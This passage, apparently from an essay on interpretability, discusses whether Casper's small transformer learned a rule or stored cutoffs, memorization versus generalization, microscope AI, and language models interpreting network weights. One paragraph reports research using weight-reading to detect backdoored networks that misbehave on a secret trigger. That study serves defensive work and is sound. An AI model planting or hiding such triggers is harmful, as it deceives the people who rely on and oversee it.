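Even a complete list of labels doesn't determine the program that produced it. For example, the 5.5 in the last step of Casper's transformer rule could be any number from 5 up to but not including 6. The pair (47, 0) has a score of −5 before this step and has to reach at least 0 to get label 1, while (50, 0) has a score of −6 and has to stay below 0. Similarly, changing the boundary x + y < 133 to x + y < 132.5 would give the same labels, because x and y are whole numbers. Casper wrote 133 as 113 + 20, which can't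 be recovered from the labels or the network.

Entirely different programs also fit, including Goldstein's table of row patterns and cutoffs, which uses no squares or roots. A fairer challenge would accept any program that gets every label right and is much shorter than a list of the answers. Casper was already this flexible in the image challenge, where he accepted a formula different from his own.

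But a rough count suggests that brevity would barely favor Casper's formula over a table of cutoffs. The formula takes about 80 characters of compact Python, or 560 bits at seven bits per character. Addition modulo 113 is very different:

| Description | Casper's rule | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| List of every answer | 12,769 bits | about 87,000 bits |
| Pattern and cutoffs for each row | about 880 bits | no saving |
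| Formula | about 560 bits | about 63 bits |

The exact figures depend on the programming language, but addition and Casper's grid differ greatly. For addition, the formula is more than a thousand times shorter than the list, and storing cutoffs doesn't help because neighboring answers always differ. On Casper's grid, the formula is only about a third shorter than the table of cutoffs, so a solver who found that table could reasonably claim to have found a good program.

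The formula has the advantage of extending beyond the grid. In row 120, it gives label 1 up to y = 12 and label 0 from there on, while the table of cutoffs has no entry for that row. But Casper's network has no vector for 120 either, and its training did not reward extending the pattern.

### Interpolation or a program

The failure to find his formula led Casper to think that hand-picked successes had encouraged a harmful belief that networks fundamentally do program induction, which means working out a program that explains the examples. He argued that if networks interpolate instead, researchers shouldn't look for anything like the clock in the modular addition network. He also expected very limited progress from attempts to explain larger models thoroughly on tasks not chosen for convenience.

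One network is enough to refute the claim that networks always learn programs, but it can't show that they usually don't. For that broader claim, Casper relied on the field's difficulties and on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network predicts by weighting its training labels according to how similar each training input is to the new one, which is a form of interpolation. But the theory holds only while the network's internal features stay roughly fixed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) lists several existing explanations of grokking, including one in which accuracy jumps late in training because the network leaves this regime.

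Heimersheim and Hobbhahn wanted to know what the network was doing, and they had found out most of it. They didn't regard the missing formula as a loss for mechanistic interpretability, nor did they expect it to improve their predictions of the network's behavior. Sharkey and colleagues later defined understanding similarly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. ARC also focuses on the network, but asks for an estimate of its error.

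Given only x and y, the solvers' explanation predicts the network's labels less accurately than Casper's formula. Their four lists match the network on 91.5 percent of pairs, while the formula matches it on 98.6 percent. The AND gate and Goldstein's four neurons do better than the lists, but they need activations from a run of the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn were right in a narrower sense, because they already had every correct label and the formula would have added nothing for any pair on the grid.

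To predict the network's outputs better than the published labels do, an explanation has to predict some of the network's roughly 180 mistakes without introducing more errors of its own. Neither they nor Goldstein report how many of the mistakes their accounts predict. That number would better measure how well they understood this network than overall agreement does.

Goldstein's compromise is that the network colors rows by a coherent procedure with interpolated cutoffs. A solver may then be able to read the procedure from the weights even if the cutoffs are just stored numbers. In that case, the solver still would not find the three inequalities in Casper's program.

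### Rules that networks do and don't learn

Whether a network learns a rule depends partly on whether it memorizes its training data first. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) studied this in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, using networks that generate 36-pixel black-and-white pictures. They divided each training picture into groups of pixels and required an even number of dark pixels in every group. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn, because a network has to account for more pixels at once.

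The networks needed about 1,000 training steps to learn the rule for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They never learned it for groups of nine or more within a million steps. The time before they began to reproduce training pictures hardly depended on the rule. It grew with the number of pictures, N, approximately as

35 × N^1.14 steps

This comes to about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. With groups of six, the networks failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures because they memorized them first, but they learned it from 4,096 or more.

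Wang and colleagues also found that the new pictures mostly combined groups the networks had already seen. They concluded that the networks had memorized valid groups and were recombining them, which would be a mixture of storage and procedure much like the one Goldstein proposed. But their evidence doesn't rule out that the networks computed the rule. A training set of 4,096 pictures contains 12,288 groups of 12 pixels, and only 2,048 different groups are valid, so nearly every valid group appears in the training data. A network that computed the rule perfectly would therefore also produce mostly groups it had already seen.

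Song and Ye ran a similar comparison on small transformers that learn division modulo a prime. They measured how long a network takes to answer unseen questions correctly and how long it takes to memorize random answers of the same total size. Smaller networks often learned the rule first, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training set. Larger ones memorized first and generalized later.

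Their primes included 113, and they trained on half of the possible pairs, as Casper did. Some of their networks still became nearly perfect on the other half. So the size of the training set alone doesn't explain why Casper's network didn't learn his rule. The rule, the way he trained the network, or both must matter.

A lack of storage is an unlikely explanation. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 262,144 weights in the two matrices of Casper's MLP could hold about 206,000 bits, or 32 times the 6,384 one-bit labels in his training set. Song and Ye's fitted formula for memorization time would give about 17 passes through the data. These estimates are crude because their networks have a different design and must choose among many more answers.

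Yet Casper's network still mislabels about 20 of its training pairs, by one commenter's measurements. If the network had room to memorize them all, Casper may have stopped training early, or a penalty on large weights may have kept it from fitting every label. Training it for longer, as Goldstein suggested, would help test these explanations. Nanda's addition network also memorized its training data before it learned the rule, so early memorization doesn't rule out learning the rule later.

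But a network has much less need to make that change on Casper's task. Within the rows of his grid, only 90 of the 12,656 pairs of neighboring points have different labels, so copying a neighbor is nearly always right. In modular addition it is always wrong, and in Wang's pictures changing a single pixel always breaks the rule. Song and Ye treat 98 or 99 percent accuracy on unseen pairs as a sign of generalization, which is sensible for division, but on Casper's grid copying the nearest known label would be about as accurate.

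*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) found that networks learn a rule more easily when one or a few inputs already help predict the output. In Casper's task, x alone determines the label in 43 of the grid's 113 rows, so a network benefits immediately from storing something about each x. It would gain much less from discovering that a single formula produces the values for different rows.

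Results from So and colleagues also give a reason for caution about Goldstein's other suggestion, to train on all of the pairs. In one of their tasks, transformers had to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two sequences. The transformers reached high accuracy in the fewest updates with a medium-sized training set and needed more updates with larger ones. More data might therefore not make Casper's curves appear any sooner, and training on every pair would leave no unseen pairs for measuring accuracy.

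### What two networks can show

Casper's two puzzles can't show which of these factors decided the outcome, because they also differ in the complexity of the rule, the share of the data used for training and the hints given to solvers. The image network also receives pixel brightnesses as ordinary numbers, while the transformer starts with an unrelated vector for each of the 113 numbers.

Small experiments could separate some of these factors. One could train the same transformer on the condition x + y < 133 alone, then add the two curves and the remainder one at a time, and repeat this with more data and longer training. If the stored lists were smooth for the simple condition but jagged for the full rule, the rule's complexity would probably be the cause. If they were jagged even for the simple condition, the likelier causes would be the separate vectors for each number or too little training.

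The commenter who defended toy problems under Casper's retrospective was thinking of this sort of use. They argued that small problems let researchers isolate one part of a difficulty, and that people can always discard solutions that don't scale. Casper replied that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that don't scale had helped make mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive.

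The transformer puzzle gives some support to both of them. Its grid is small enough that outsiders could check every label, compare two explanations of the same network and notice that the formula wasn't the only reasonable program. These conditions are unusual, since nobody can list all the inputs of a large language model. The puzzle also doesn't show how often such a model learns something more general than a table.

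### Microscope AI

Casper also thought the result weakened the case for "microscope AI", the idea of learning about the world by studying what a trained model has learned. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if a model outperforms every human-designed tool in a field, it probably represents something people don't yet know. For example, scientists might learn how proteins fold by studying models that predict protein structures. Casper worried that even an excellent explanation of a model might not lead to useful knowledge of its subject.

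His transformer is a weak test of this, because the labels for the whole grid were already public and the network could not provide any new facts. A better test is the transformer described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when the researchers searched for a formula to fit the model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

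Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the model received its data. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and assigned each interval a random starting vector, so the vectors for neighboring positions were initially unrelated. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the vectors gave only a rough map of space. A linear fit from the vectors to the true coordinates explained about 86 percent of the variation. A model that can't measure distances accurately is unlikely to learn a law of gravity that depends on them. Casper's transformer also started with unrelated vectors for neighboring numbers, which may be one reason its lists are jagged.

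Liu and colleagues next gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces instead.

How much a microscope reveals depends on choices made before training. The ellipses also complicate Casper's argument, because a model that fits curves can still contain real knowledge. Someone who knew no astronomy and found ellipses in the model would have learned something important about planets. But Liu and colleagues already knew the answer they were looking for, and restricted the model to recent positions because Newton's law depends only on the current state. A scientist studying an unknown subject would have no such guide.

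### Simulating a network and stating its rule

Language models can now work directly with the weights of small networks, but the most accurate results don't always involve finding a rule. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict other networks' outputs from their weights. These networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters, excluding embeddings.

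At first, the language model had to work through a target's whole MLP in one pass, and its accuracy stayed at 45 percent, which it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. Kabra and colleagues then had the language model do only the main multiplications of weights by activations, in five passes per input, while ordinary code handled the remaining steps and passed the results along. This system reproduced the outputs of unseen networks with 99 percent accuracy.

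A simulation like this provides the same information as running the network, an output for each input, so someone who wanted the rule would still have to work it out. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that any computer can do the arithmetic exactly, but they wanted to find out whether a language model could learn to use weights as input at all.

These targets also had no rule to state, because Kabra and colleagues had trained each one on a random assignment of 1,000 tokens to ten classes. The shortest full description of such a task is essentially the table of assignments. The language model didn't receive the targets' embeddings, which are the natural place for a network to store such a table. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found most of the answer for Casper's transformer in its embeddings.

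A second experiment suggests that simulating a network and describing it are different skills. Kabra and colleagues trained the language model to answer a fixed set of questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network had learned a shortcut for a particular input. They used the answers to look for backdoors, which make a network misbehave when it receives a secret trigger. Given a clean network and a backdoored one, the method rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 81 percent of the time. The figure fell to 73 percent when they started from the version of the language model that had already learned to simulate networks. The earlier training helped with only one of the four kinds of backdoor they tested.

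Other work comes closer to reading a rule. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could recognize which game a small network plays from its raw weights, and could write the weights of a working game-playing network without training it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results, then tested how much a model can read from each kind of network.

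The first test used a network that Astra had written to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated the network's weights into Python. They could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also recovered the network's design: two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. A model can therefore read a program from weights when the program was written directly into them. Only 4 percent of this network's weights were nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights were nonzero in a comparable network produced by ordinary training.

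Astra did much worse with networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on three new games. It identified where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, the player has to hit moles using the action that normally does nothing. Astra identified the game from its nine holes but inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls toward a spaceship and has to dodge the ship's bullets. Astra missed that the bullets come from the ship.

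Astra's misreading of the Whac-A-Mole network is the more serious of the two errors. That network can't score without choosing the right action when it reaches a mole, so its weights had to contain the information Astra misread. By contrast, a network can learn to dodge bullets without representing who fired them, so its weights may not contain that fact, just as Casper's network may not contain his formula.

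Whoever interprets the weights can also get a correct answer from memory. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, with no tools and no class names. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, Claude named all ten classes in the right order. Ahmed then renumbered the classes and asked again with a slightly different prompt. Claude found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but it assumed the usual order and was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook an accurate classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and called the output for trees "frog".

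Most of these tests were single runs, and a model with tools might do better. Even so, renumbering the classes is an easy way to check whether a model's answer comes from the weights it was given or from its training data.
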